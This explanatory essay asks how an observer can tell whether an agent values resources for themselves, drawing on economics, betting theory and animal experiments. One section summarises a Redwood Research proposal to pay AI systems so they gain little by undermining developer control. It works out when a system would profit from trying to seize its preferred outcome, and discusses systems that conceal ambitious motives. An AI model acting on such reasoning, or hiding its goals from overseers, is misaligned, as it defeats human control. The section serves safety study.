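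A second experiment makes it less likely that the high earners just liked having a pile of chocolates. Participants earned jokes instead and had to get through all of them in three minutes, so if they earned too many, the jokes would go by too quickly to enjoy. The best number of jokes averaged 6.6. People whom the researchers first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9, while those who weren't asked earned 11.3 and reported being less happy. A person who valued the jokes as possessions would have no reason to want fewer after thinking about it.

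Other explanations are harder to rule out. The participants had little to do except press a button, and some may have thought the experimenters wanted them to press it. They could also have taken the prompt as a hint to press it less. Hsee says only that the result may apply outside the laboratory.

Later studies that extended the experiment also found overearning. Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues (2020), in *When enough is not enough*, ran one paid laboratory study with 153 people and another with 185, of whom 133 returned for a second session. People overearned less in the second session, so they seem to have learned something, but they still overearned. Greedier people overearned more in both studies. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that they did so because pursuing wealth mattered more to them, not because they minded the work less. In *Mind over money* (2026), reminders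 of money increased overearning, but they had less effect on participants who had done an eight-minute mindfulness exercise.

Overearning therefore seems to have at least two sources, inattention and attachment to wealth. An observer can partly separate them by asking the agent to consider what the resources are for. Someone who has been accumulating mindlessly may then cut back, as the people earning jokes did. A miser has no reason to cut back, and neither does a philanthropist with an unbounded goal.

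### Finding a payment that satisfies an AI system

AI developers have a practical interest in satiation. Training can give an AI system preferences that its developers did not intend, such as a preference for high scores from whoever grades its work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers should satisfy such preferences when doing so is cheap, so that the system has little to gain by working against them. The proposal includes a procedure for finding out how much is nearly enough:

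1. Choose a task like those the system will do in ordinary use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for cases in which developers catch the system undermining their control.
3. Offer a choice between a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the system wants most. If the gamble fails, the system gets the neutral outcome.
4. Adjust S until the system is roughly indifferent between the two.
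5. Repeat this for other tasks, and then pay S in ordinary use for as long as the system appears to cooperate.

If the neutral outcome has utility 0 and the best cheap outcome has utility 1, indifference means S has utility 0.99, ignoring the bonus. Suppose the system could try to seize the best cheap outcome, and would get the neutral one if it failed. It gains by trying only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will provide S. That threshold is about 0.89 at 90% confidence and about 0.50 at 50%.

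Developers can't tell from S alone whether the system has a satiation point. A system that valued every dollar equally, without limit, would be indifferent between $49.50 for certain and a 99% chance of $50. Developers would learn more by raising the prize to $5,000. That system would then want $4,950 for certain, while one with no use for more than $40 would accept $39.60 whether the prize was $50 or $5,000.

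Measuring how much a system wants would not show why it wants it. Redwood Research classes a preference for reward as easy to satisfy if the system wants the reward itself, but as hard to satisfy if it wants the kind of reward that brings long-term power. The terminal want therefore has a limit and the instrumental one doesn't, which is the reverse of what Aristotle expected.

In a small trial with two samples, Redwood Research gave Claude 4.6 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, a draft of the proposal and a question about the Stamp Act. In one sample, the model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, up to $50. It chose the donation but denied having preferences of the kind described. Redwood Research acknowledges that this offer was a mistake, because the guaranteed option was at least as good as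 the gamble. In the other sample, the limit on the gamble was $60, and the model declined to choose. Two samples with fixed offers could not show at what point the model would be indifferent between the options. The denials are also hard to interpret, because a model might give them whether or not it had such preferences.

The procedure has other difficulties. A system may not believe that the developers will give it what they promise, and it may treat an artificial lottery differently from uncertainty about its own abilities. The experiments also assume that what the system wants in one task is separate from what it wants in another. If it wants the developers to store its weights (the numbers set by training) permanently, they cannot honestly offer this in one experiment and withhold it in the next. A satisfied system might also work less hard. Developers can test for this and may be able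 to correct it with more training, but that training could make the system harder to satisfy.

The most serious problem is a system that conceals an ambitious motive. Redwood Research gives the example of a system whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious ones drive nearly everything the system does, although it still stands to lose what the developers give it if they catch it.

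## Risk-taking as the goal comes within reach

A goal with a fixed cost affects how an agent gambles long before the agent can pay for it. Suppose the well foundation's directors want a single deep well that costs exactly 100 units, and have no use for a partly dug well or for spare units. For them, ending with 99 units is as bad as ending with none, and 150 is no better than 100. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expected value of any plan is its chance of reaching 100. The directors will choose the risks that maximize this chance, so how much they stake can depend on how far they are from the target.

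The growth fund's managers have no such threshold if their taste for wealth is smooth, meaning that each extra unit always adds a little value. The amount they stake depends only on how much they have. This suggests that behavior can distinguish the two kinds of agent, because an instrumental accumulator adjusts its risks to its distance from some target and stops taking them when it gets there, while a terminal accumulator does neither.

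### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how to gamble for a fixed target in their book *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). In the simplest case, a gambler may stake any amount up to their whole fortune on each bet, and wins or loses the amount staked. Dubins and Savage proved that when each bet is more likely to lose than to win, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Schweinsberg, 2005, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*).

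Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, shows how to calculate the chance of success. If each bet has a 40% chance of winning:

- With 50 units, the directors stake all 50 and reach 100 with probability 0.40.
- With 75 units, they stake 25. They reach 100 with probability 0.4, and otherwise have 50 units left, which gives them another chance of 0.4. Their total chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.
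- With 25 units, they have to win twice in a row, so their chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

An agent that started with 75 units and staked 25 every time would have about a 0.58 chance of reaching its goal. If it staked one unit every time, its chance would be about one in 25,000.

Bold play works because it reduces the total amount staked. On average, each unit staked at these odds loses 0.2 units. From 75 units, bold play stakes 25 + 0.6 × 50 = 55 units on average and so loses 11, which leaves an average of 64. Since the directors always finish with either 0 or 100, an average of 64 means a 64% chance of success. Steady bets of 25 total about 83 units on average and lose about 16.5.

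Managers who value every unit equally refuse all these bets, because each one lowers their expected wealth. Managers who value wealth by its logarithm also refuse, since they dislike risk as well. At these odds only the directors bet, and they risk a quarter of the target or more.

However, an observer shouldn't expect the directors to stake exactly what bold play prescribes, because other stakes are sometimes just as good. With 37.5 units, staking everything would give them a 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256 chance of success. Staking 12.5 would take them to either 50 or 25 units and give them the same chance, 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.256.

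A limit on stakes can make bold play a mistake. Suppose the directors have 49 units and may stake at most 30 at a time. If they stake 30 and lose, they have 19 units, and three wins in a row would take them only to 98. If they stake 29 and lose, they have 20, and three wins would take them to exactly 100. Schweinsberg uses this kind of example to explain Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth's earlier result that under many such limits bold play is not optimal when the chance of winning is small enough. A more reliable clue than bold play is that the directors accept bets that lose on average, and never stake more than they still need.

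### Favorable bets and the fixed-fraction rule

Better odds change what every agent does. Suppose each bet now has a 60% chance of winning. Managers who value wealth by its logarithm choose the fraction f of their fund that maximizes

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

At the maximum, 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. They stake 20% of what they have, such as 10 units out of 50, 15 out of 75 or 20 out of 100. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly described in 1956. Managers who count every unit equally stake the whole fund each time, because each unit staked gains 0.2 on average.

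If the directors have no deadline, they now want the smallest stakes possible. Starting with 75 units, they would fail with probability 0.16 if they played boldly, but with probability less than one in a trillion if they staked one unit at a time. *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable*, a set of exercises in probability, shows that a gambler who can make arbitrarily small bets can bring their chance of success as close to certainty as they wish, however little they start with.

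So an agent that needs a fixed amount can be either much bolder or much more cautious than one that simply likes wealth. In both cases, it stops taking risks as soon as it reaches the target. If directors who play boldly go from 50 units to 100 in one bet, they cut their next stake from 50 to zero. After the same rise, managers who follow the Kelly rule double their stake from 10 to 20.

### Deadlines

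Tiny stakes suit the directors only if they have many bets left. Suppose they have 50 units, a 60% chance of winning each bet and one bet left. They must stake all 50, and they succeed with probability 0.60. With three bets left, they do best by staking 25. They then have a 0.84 chance of success if they win and hold 75 units, or a 0.36 chance if they lose and hold 25. Their overall chance is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.648. Managers who follow the Kelly rule stake 10 units in either case, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of bets left.

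Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, studied the same problem for an investor who can adjust a portfolio continuously and wants the best possible chance of having a given amount of wealth by a fixed date. The solution is closely related to a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a certain level and nothing otherwise. The investor's goal is also all-or-nothing, so the best plan is to trade as if reproducing the option's payoff.

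In the simplest version, cash earns nothing and share prices follow a random walk with constant average growth and volatility. If the target is b, the stock is s, the annual volatility of shares is σ and there are τ years left, the investor should hold

b φ(Φ⁻¹(s/b)) / (σ√τ)

units of shares. Here Φ⁻¹(s/b) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction s/b of the area to its left, and φ is the height of the curve there. The table applies this formula to the directors, for a target of 100 units and shares that gain 3% a year on average with a volatility of 20%. The managers value wealth by its logarithm and therefore keep 0.03/0.2² = 75% of their fund in shares. Both endowments may borrow.

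| Stock | Directors' shares, four years left | Directors' shares, one year left | Managers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 199 | 38 |
| 75 | 79 | 159 | 56 |
| 90 | 44 | 88 | 68 |
| 99 | 7 | 13 | 74 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

As their stock rises from 50 to 100, the directors sell all their shares while the managers double theirs. If the directors' stock stays at 75 as the deadline approaches, they borrow to buy more shares, and the managers do nothing. An observer who could see both portfolios could easily tell the directors from the managers.

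An agent may stop taking risks before it has the full cost of its goal, though. If cash earned 5% a year and the directors needed 100 units in ten years, they could secure the well as soon as they had 100/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 61 units. They would then sell all their shares, although an observer who knew the well's price might think they were still far short.

Few goals are as strict as the deep well. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's approach to investors with varying degrees of risk aversion, who may care about the size of a shortfall as well as the chance of one. If 99 units would pay for a well that was nearly as good, the directors would have less reason to borrow heavily at the last moment. Their behavior would still depend on the target, but the pattern would be weaker and harder to detect.

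### Birds that need to survive the night

Biologists have tested similar predictions on animals. A small bird in winter cannot feed at night, so it must have enough energy at dusk to last until morning. According to the energy-budget rule, the bird should choose a steady source of food if it expects to have more than enough energy, and a variable source with the same average if it expects to fall short.

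Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the reasoning behind the rule. If the bird's energy at dusk is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs R to survive, its chance of survival is

1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. When μ is greater than R, more variation lowers this chance. When μ is less than R, more variation raises it. For example, a bird that needs 100 units and is certain to get 90 will die, but if its intake averages 90 with a standard deviation of 20, it has a 31% chance of surviving.

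The first experiment, by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam in 1980, used small songbirds called yellow-eyed juncos. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* explains that the birds chose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. They avoided risk when they were getting plenty of energy and sought it when they were getting too little.

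Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test with four birds of a related species. When Caraco took a bird's food away in the morning, it still needed about 602 seeds to get through the day and night. In the rich condition, the bird went without food for one hour and then got 120 seeds an hour, for a total of 900 by the end of the day. In the poor condition, it went without for four hours and then got 60 an hour, for a total of only 270. A third condition roughly matched the bird's needs. In each experiment, the bird first made 24 visits to learn what the two feeding stations offered and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

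| Expected energy | Experiments | Preferred constant food | Preferred variable food | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| About enough | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Too little | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

These results are striking. Two of the birds went through all three conditions, so differences between individuals can't explain the change. But there were only four birds, and the shortage was sudden. Caraco reports a reviewer's suggestion that animals in permanently poor surroundings might respond differently, and notes that such animals might do better to use less energy than to gamble.

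Later studies were much less favorable. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. Houston and Rosenström also point out that if an animal can choose repeatedly, the rule never predicts that it will abandon the variable option after a loss, because a loss leaves the animal even shorter of energy. But monkeys and people often abandon an option after a bad outcome.

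Lim and colleagues defend the rule in a weaker form. They note that the leading rival, which predicts that animals avoid variable amounts of food whatever their energy budget, matched only 8 of the same 35 studies. Negative results also tended to come from larger species, which can more easily survive a night without enough food. More importantly, the rule should matter only near the threshold. If a bird needs 1 unit and the standard deviation is 0.33, choosing the variable food lowers its chance of survival by 38 percentage points when it expects 1.1 units, but by only 6.5 points when it expects 1.5. At 2.3 units, the difference is nearly zero, so natural selection would hardly favor one choice over the other.

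This is a reasonable explanation for some of the failures, but it makes the rule harder to test. If almost any choice far from the threshold is compatible with the rule, an experiment there can't count against it. The researchers would have to work out in advance how much each choice affects survival, then check whether preferences are stronger where the effect is larger.

More recent evidence is similarly mixed. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in risky patches than in steady ones when travel between patches was quick. When travel took longer, which made food harder to get, they spent equal time in both. They became more tolerant of risk, as the rule suggests, but did not come to prefer it.

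Animals may also have more than one threshold. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, surviving the night is worth 5, and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. Suppose a bird needs 80 units of energy to survive and 120 to breed as well, and every food source averages 100. A constant source is worth 5, one that gives 80 or 120 with equal probability is worth 6, and one that gives 60 or 140 with equal probability is worth 3.5. The bird should therefore choose the moderate risk, and rufous hummingbirds do prefer intermediate variation. A foundation saving for both a cheap project and an expensive one might behave the same way, and an observer looking for bold play would miss it.

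Even if a junco's choices matched the energy-budget rule perfectly, that would not show that the bird values food as a means. Natural selection may favor birds that take risks when they are short of energy, but the bird may only be hungry and want food more urgently. The experiments can show that a threshold affects behavior, but they leave open whether the animal has the threshold in mind.

### Where the signature fails

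Some agents that accumulate resources as a means have no fixed target. If the directors want as many ordinary wells as possible, they make the same bets as managers who value units the way the directors value wells. The signature can therefore reveal only bounded goals, so the absence of bold play is weak evidence that an agent values resources for themselves.

A distant target can also have little effect on behavior. Suppose the directors start with one unit, can make bets with a 60% chance of winning, and want to reach 100 units soon. Staking 20% each time makes their fund grow by about 2% per bet, so they need roughly 230 bets. They need fast growth for most of the way, so they have reason to bet much as managers with logarithmic utility of wealth would. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) examines strategies that stake a fixed fraction at first and switch to bold play near the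 target. In computer experiments, switching shortly before the target saved time but slightly increased the risk of ruin, while switching too early took longer and succeeded less often. An observer who watched only the first 150 bets might see no difference between the directors and the managers.

With unfair bets, distance from the goal matters less as long as the directors can stake any amount they have. From 12.5 units, they still stake everything, although they have only a 6.4% chance of winning three times in a row. If they could stake only one unit at a time, their chance of reaching the goal would be so small that it would hardly matter whether they gambled. They would then be like a bird so short of energy that neither food source is likely to save it.

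Terminal accumulators can have thresholds too. Suppose a regulator will close any endowment that has less than 50 units at the end of the year. Managers with 40 units on the last day would accept an unfair bet, because refusing it would mean losing the fund. They want to keep the fund for its own sake, but need 50 units as a means of doing so. Other managers might accept unfair bets because each extra unit matters more to them than the last. If they valued wealth by its square, they would stake all 100 units on a 40% chance of doubling them, since 0.4 × 200² = 16,000 is more than 100² = 10,000. If they won, they would stake all 200, whereas the directors would never have risked their 100 units.

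Managers who want a round number are the hardest to distinguish from the directors. If they want exactly 100 units and care about nothing else, they have the same all-or-nothing payoff as the directors. They stake the same amounts, borrow as the deadline approaches and stop at the same point. As with the coin collector, changing the cost of the directors' goal can tell them apart. If the deep well's cost rises to 120 units, directors who have 75 units and are making unfair bets increase their stake from 25 to 45, while the managers still stake 25.

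## Offers to exchange resources for progress on the goal

Satiation and bold play can reveal what an agent wants only if some finite stock of resources would satisfy it. Directors who want as many wells as possible never have enough, but an observer can still find out whether they would trade resources for wells. Suppose a driller offers wells to two organizations in exchange for part of their endowments. The growth fund's managers have no use for wells and refuse however many the driller offers, while the well foundation's directors agree if the driller offers enough.

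The observer has to know what the agent wants, or at least offer several things it might plausibly want. If a foundation is saving for a hospital and refuses to trade its money for wells, the refusal doesn't show whether it values money for itself.

### What a kept unit is worth

By selling a unit, the directors give up its shadow price, the wells that it would have paid for later. Let λₜ be that price in year t. A unit pays for one well in year 50, so λ₅₀ = 1. A unit kept in year 49 grows to 1.05 units, so λ₄₉ = 1.05. Each earlier year adds another factor of 1.05, which gives

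λₜ = 1.05⁵⁰⁻ᵗ.

In year 0, a unit is worth 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5 wells. The directors would get 1,147 wells by waiting, so they refuse to sell the whole fund at 10 wells per unit, which would give them 1,000, but accept at 12, which would give them 1,200. By year 40 a unit is worth 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 wells, so they would accept an offer of 2 wells per unit.

The economist Robert Dorfman explained in 1969 how such prices work in general. Texas A&M University's *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2023) sets out his argument. An agent should use up a resource until the immediate gain from using a little more equals the value of what that amount would have added to the stock. Along the best plan, the shadow price follows

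−dλ/dt = ∂u/∂k + λ ∂f/∂k,

where k is the stock, u is the rate at which the agent is currently gaining what it values, and f is the rate at which the stock grows. The price falls as time runs out for a unit to produce benefits (the first term) or further units (the second). The foundation's money digs nothing before year 50, so the first term is zero and the price falls only because the money has less time to grow. For managers who enjoy having the fund each year, the first term is positive. Their units have a shadow price too, but they measure it in the enjoyment of wealth, and no number of wells adds to that.

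### Why a refusal proves little

The directors of both endowments refuse an offer of 10 wells per unit in year 0, so the refusal doesn't help tell the two apart. An observer who compared the offer with the current cost of a well, normally a whole unit, might mistake the refusal for evidence that the directors love money.

An observer who knows about shadow prices can still misjudge one, because it depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the endowments can also invest in the risky venture, which gains 10% a year on average. Directors who count every well equally put the fund into it and expect 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 wells from each unit. Directors who value each doubling equally choose the safe return and expect 11.5. Both value money purely as a means, but the cautious directors would accept 12 wells per unit and the others would refuse 100. If the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that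 directors who value money only as a means would refuse 12 for a reason like this, a refusal multiplies the odds that the agent is a terminal accumulator by 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

The directors must also not expect to see the offer again. If they know that the driller will still be offering 2 wells per unit in year 50, a unit kept in year 40 will yield 1.63 × 2 ≈ 3.3 wells, so they refuse the offer in year 40 even though it exceeds the old threshold of 1.6.

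When the directors accept, they are spending, so the observer learns their motive only by ending or at least interrupting the accumulation phase. Offering to buy a single unit limits the interruption, because the other 99 can keep growing. Acceptance isn't conclusive either, since managers might take the wells to attract donors, and an agent that fears losing its fund may accept less than 11.5.

When an agent has mixed motives, the smallest offer it accepts can measure its attachment to the fund. If directors value a unit still in the fund in year 50 as much as one and a half wells, their threshold in year 0 is 1.5 × 11.5 ≈ 17.2 wells per unit, so they refuse 12 but accept 18. If they value a kept unit at only half a well, they already plan to spend everything, and their threshold is the usual 11.5.

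### Handing the fund to an ally

An observer doesn't have to offer more than the shadow price if they instead ask the agent to give its resources to someone who shares its goal and would use them better. A unit given in year 0 to the earlier investor, who earns 6% a year, becomes 1.06⁵⁰ ≈ 18.4 wells if the investor digs them, and none if the investor turns out to want something else. The directors agree if they are more than 11.5/18.4 ≈ 62% confident that the investor will dig the wells, while the managers refuse however confident they are.

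By year 40, the comparison is between 1.8 and 1.6 wells, and the directors need 91% confidence. A request to hand over the fund is therefore most informative early, when an offer to buy units would have to be very high. If the investor also waits until year 50, the test doesn't start any spending.

Someone who only wants wealth to exist, no matter who holds it, passes this test as easily as the directors do. The observer can tell this person from the directors by changing what the recipient is good at. The table assumes that everyone believes the recipient's promises, and that the person in the last column cares about total wealth in year 50, just before any digging.

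| Proposed recipient | Directors who want wells | Managers who want a large fund of their own | Someone who wants wealth to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 6%, then digs one well per unit | Agree | Refuse | Agrees |
| Earns 6% and never digs | Refuse | Refuse | Agrees |
| Earns 5%, then digs two wells per unit | Agree | Refuse | Doesn't mind either way |

Warren Buffett's decision to give away his fortune is a real example of such a transfer. *Warren Buffett gives away his fortune* (Loomis, 2006) reported that Buffett, then 75 and worth $44 billion, would give away 85% of his wealth, most of it to the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. In *A conversation with Warren Buffett* (Loomis, 2006), he explained why he had waited, and his explanation is an argument about shadow prices. He thought philanthropy would matter as much in 20 years as it did then, so people whose money grew quickly should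 fund later philanthropy and leave current philanthropy to people whose money grew slowly. He stopped waiting because he had found a large foundation run by people he trusted and thought would be better at giving money away than he was.

When Loomis suggested that the theory also happened to suit him, Buffett laughed and agreed. He was having fun, and for a while he had also wanted to keep control of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. For decades he had several motives for the same conduct, and nobody could have told them apart by watching him invest. The gift is better evidence, though at 75 he could not count on holding the shares much longer.

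According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation also had to spend all of each year's gift, on top of the roughly 5% of its assets that it would have given away anyway.

Buffett later stopped giving to the Gates Foundation and directed nearly $6 billion in stock to his children's foundations, as Revell (2026) reported in *Warren Buffett excludes Gates Foundation from his annual donations of Berkshire stock*. An observer who looked only at his giving to the Gates Foundation would have seen him refuse an ally, although he was still giving the shares away. It is therefore worth proposing several recipients before concluding that an agent won't part with its resources.

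People may also refuse an ally because they want to do the good themselves. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, assumed that donors care whether a gift comes from them or from someone else. Economists call the satisfaction of giving "warm glow". Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, tested for it by fixing in advance how much a charity would receive. Every dollar a participant gave replaced a dollar from the experimenters, so someone who cared only about the charity had no reason to give. About 57% gave anyway, and participants gave an average of 20% of their money. But in *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie compared how much people gave when others gave a little and when others gave a lot, and found only weak warm glow.

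Directors with this motive might keep a fund that an ally would use better, yet still spend all of it on wells. The observer could propose a recipient who would own the money but leave the digging to the directors. The directors should like this arrangement, while the managers would still refuse it.

### Leaving resources for others

Agents that value resources as means may also keep them usable for other people without being asked. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that instrumental goals come with implicit constraints that terminal goals lack. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This baker doesn't mind if the oven melts or the leftover eggs break after the cake is done. But if the baker first has to go out for cocoa powder, and the oven melts or the eggs break during that errand, there may be no cake. The baker therefore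 has to get the cocoa without making the other steps much harder.

In the second example, a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and a customer orders a cake. The chef doesn't know what later customers will want, and colleagues are busy with other dishes. So the chef avoids wasting ingredients, puts the eggs back where the others will look for them, and tries to leave them enough clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about this cake might take all of these at the start.

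Wentworth and Lorell hope the idea extends beyond the restaurant. If most goals depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoided spoiling those resources for others would rarely get in anyone's way. They suggest building AI systems whose goals are all instrumental, which they think would be much safer.

If they are right, the way an agent treats shared resources might show, while it is still accumulating them, whether it values them for themselves or as means. The errand for cocoa doesn't show this, because the growth fund's managers look after their assets as carefully as the baker looks after the eggs. The restaurant example is more promising. If a neighboring foundation could dig 20 wells this year with a unit that the directors could turn into only 11.5, the directors should hand it over without prompting from an observer, while the managers should keep it.

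However, this works only because the neighbor also wants wells. The researcher Max Harms, writing as Raelifin, made this objection to the restaurant example. The chefs all share an end, and any two agents who know they share an end will naturally coordinate, whether or not instrumental goals are special. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. The directors have as much reason as the managers to guard their fund from people who want hospitals or yachts.

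Harms also predicted that an AI system with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with subgoals that serve a wide variety of ends. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen livable for cockroaches. Wentworth's condition likewise protects people only to the extent that they need what most other agents need.

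The constraints may not always protect allies either. For example, a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops all the other chefs from cooking, but does it for the good of the restaurant. Another participant suggested that a planner with too many tasks to consider at once could put an internal price, called a shadow price, on every robot-hour and every ton of iron ore, and adjust the prices until each resource went where it did the most good. A chef who thought this way would have no rule against using the last eggs, and would use them whenever the cake was worth more than anything a colleague could make with them. An observer who sees an agent take resources from an ally would need some idea of how much each one's use of them is worth before calling the agent a hoarder.

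### Refusing on purpose

Another critic of Wentworth and Lorell's argument said that it fails in law enforcement and war, where an agent has to protect every subgoal against opponents. Bargaining is a milder conflict, but it also gives an agent reasons to refuse offers it likes and to hide what it wants.

Suppose the driller offers 12 wells for a unit in year 0, and the directors think that refusing might bring an immediate second offer of 20. If it doesn't, they keep the unit, which is worth about 11.47 wells. Refusing gets them more wells on average if the chance of a second offer is above (12 − 11.47)/(20 − 11.47) ≈ 6%. If the first offer were 18, the chance would have to be above about 77%. A bargainer therefore risks least by refusing an offer just above the shadow price, even though such an offer looks like the most precise test.

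The observer can remove this incentive by asking the directors for the lowest price they would accept and then drawing an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as their price, they sell at the offered price. Otherwise they keep the unit and get no second chance. If they named 15, they could miss a sale at 13 that they would have liked, and if they named 8, they could have to sell at 9 and regret it. They therefore do best by naming their true lowest price, as long as they believe the observer will follow the rules.

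This doesn't help if the answer reveals valuable information. Suppose landowners would raise the cost of a well by 10% if they learned what the foundation was saving for. If the directors revealed this by selling one unit, the other 99 units would buy about 103 fewer wells than the 1,135 they would have bought otherwise. The directors would therefore want about 115 wells for that unit instead of 11.5, and both they and the managers would refuse an observer's offer of 12.

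The managers may also have reason to hide their goal, since donors and partners prefer agents whose goals they like. If a reputation for digging wells would bring in five units of donations, the managers gain by selling one unit for 12 wells and adding the donations to the fund. They would not sell 50 units for the same reputation. Large trades are therefore harder to fake, but directors who accept one spend much of the fund. In the transfer test, managers could pretend to give the fund away by choosing a recipient they secretly control. The observer can prevent this by choosing the recipient, but then the directors have less reason to trust that recipient.

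## What the agent does when its goal loses its worth

An observer can wait for something to make the agent's goal worthless instead of making offers, which interrupt the accumulation phase if the agent accepts. Suppose that in year 40 a new pipeline brings free, clean water to everyone the well foundation hoped to help. A unit of money still pays for one well and the fund still earns 5%, but nobody needs wells any more. A good test must change what the directors can achieve without changing their resources, and the pipeline does this.

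When the goal loses its worth, the directors' shadow price for resources drops to zero, while nothing changes for the growth fund's managers. But the directors may keep reinvesting if it takes no effort, since they lose nothing by letting it continue. The observer therefore learns more if accumulation requires some sacrifice.

Suppose the fund grows from 704 units in year 40 to 1,147 in year 50 only with hard work, and otherwise stays at 704. The table shows what the 443 extra units are worth to three groups, measured in the value of a well before the pipeline.

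| Who runs the endowment | Before the pipeline | After the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who want only wells | 443 | 0 |
| Directors who also value a kept unit at half a well | 443 | 222 |
| Managers who value a kept unit as much as a well | 443 | 443 |

If the work requires them to give up the equivalent of 100 wells, only the first group stops. If it requires 300, the second group stops too. Offers to buy units could not have distinguished the first two groups, because both would have accepted the same prices.

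But if the fund owned shares in drilling companies, the pipeline would reduce the fund's value, and the managers might change their behavior too. The agent must also know that its goal has lost its worth, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### Rats that no longer want the food

Psychologists have run this kind of test on animals for decades and call it outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for, and a control group averse to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food for it.

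In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so the difference wasn't just an effect of having been ill. Withholding the food also mattered, because rats that received it could have learned from scratch that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Instead, they had to combine what they already knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

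Rats don't always work less for a reward after it has been paired with illness. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier work in which Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution and then made them ill once with an injection. Only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less. The others pressed as much as before, apparently because they had not yet found out that they disliked it.

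The 2005 experiments suggest that this problem is worse for actions far removed from the reward. Sixteen rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar. Eight received the injection immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The two groups had worked at similar rates, between 5.5 and 6.9 of each action per minute. In the next day's test without sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much.

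In a second experiment, every rat received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Accumulating resources is usually more like the first action, since many steps separate it from the goal. An agent may therefore keep accumulating resources for a while after its goal becomes worthless, even if it wanted them only as means.

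### Habit as a rival explanation

Long practice may also make an agent persist. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* gives the standard account, which goes back to Adams. After moderate training, rats press a lever less once its reward is devalued, but after much more training they keep pressing. They resemble Allport's miser, who stays thrifty after he no longer needs to be. Most psychologists instead call the rats' persistence a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the pressing without any thought of the reward.

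The effect of long training is less reliable than this account suggests. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they drank some beforehand. Some rats became more sensitive to devaluation with further training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that were insensitive to devaluation at the start of training, before they'd had time to form a habit in the usual sense.

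The evidence from people is weaker still. In one experiment, participants pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos, some in a single session and others in six sessions over three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The group with more training kept pressing for that snack, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits through training, including attempts to repeat that experiment. *The evaluation of devaluation* used money instead of snacks and also found that longer training had no effect. It suggests that many apparent habits arise because the experimenters did not fully devalue the reward. For example, someone who has eaten plenty of M&Ms may still want a few for later.

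An agent that keeps accumulating resources may value them for themselves, be acting from habit, or still have some use for them. *Stimulus control of habits* shows one way to separate the first two. Rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as healthy rats when no pellets came, but pressed less once pellets arrived. If they had come to enjoy pressing for its own sake, the pellets would have given them less reason to stop, although an unpleasant result might have made pressing less enjoyable.

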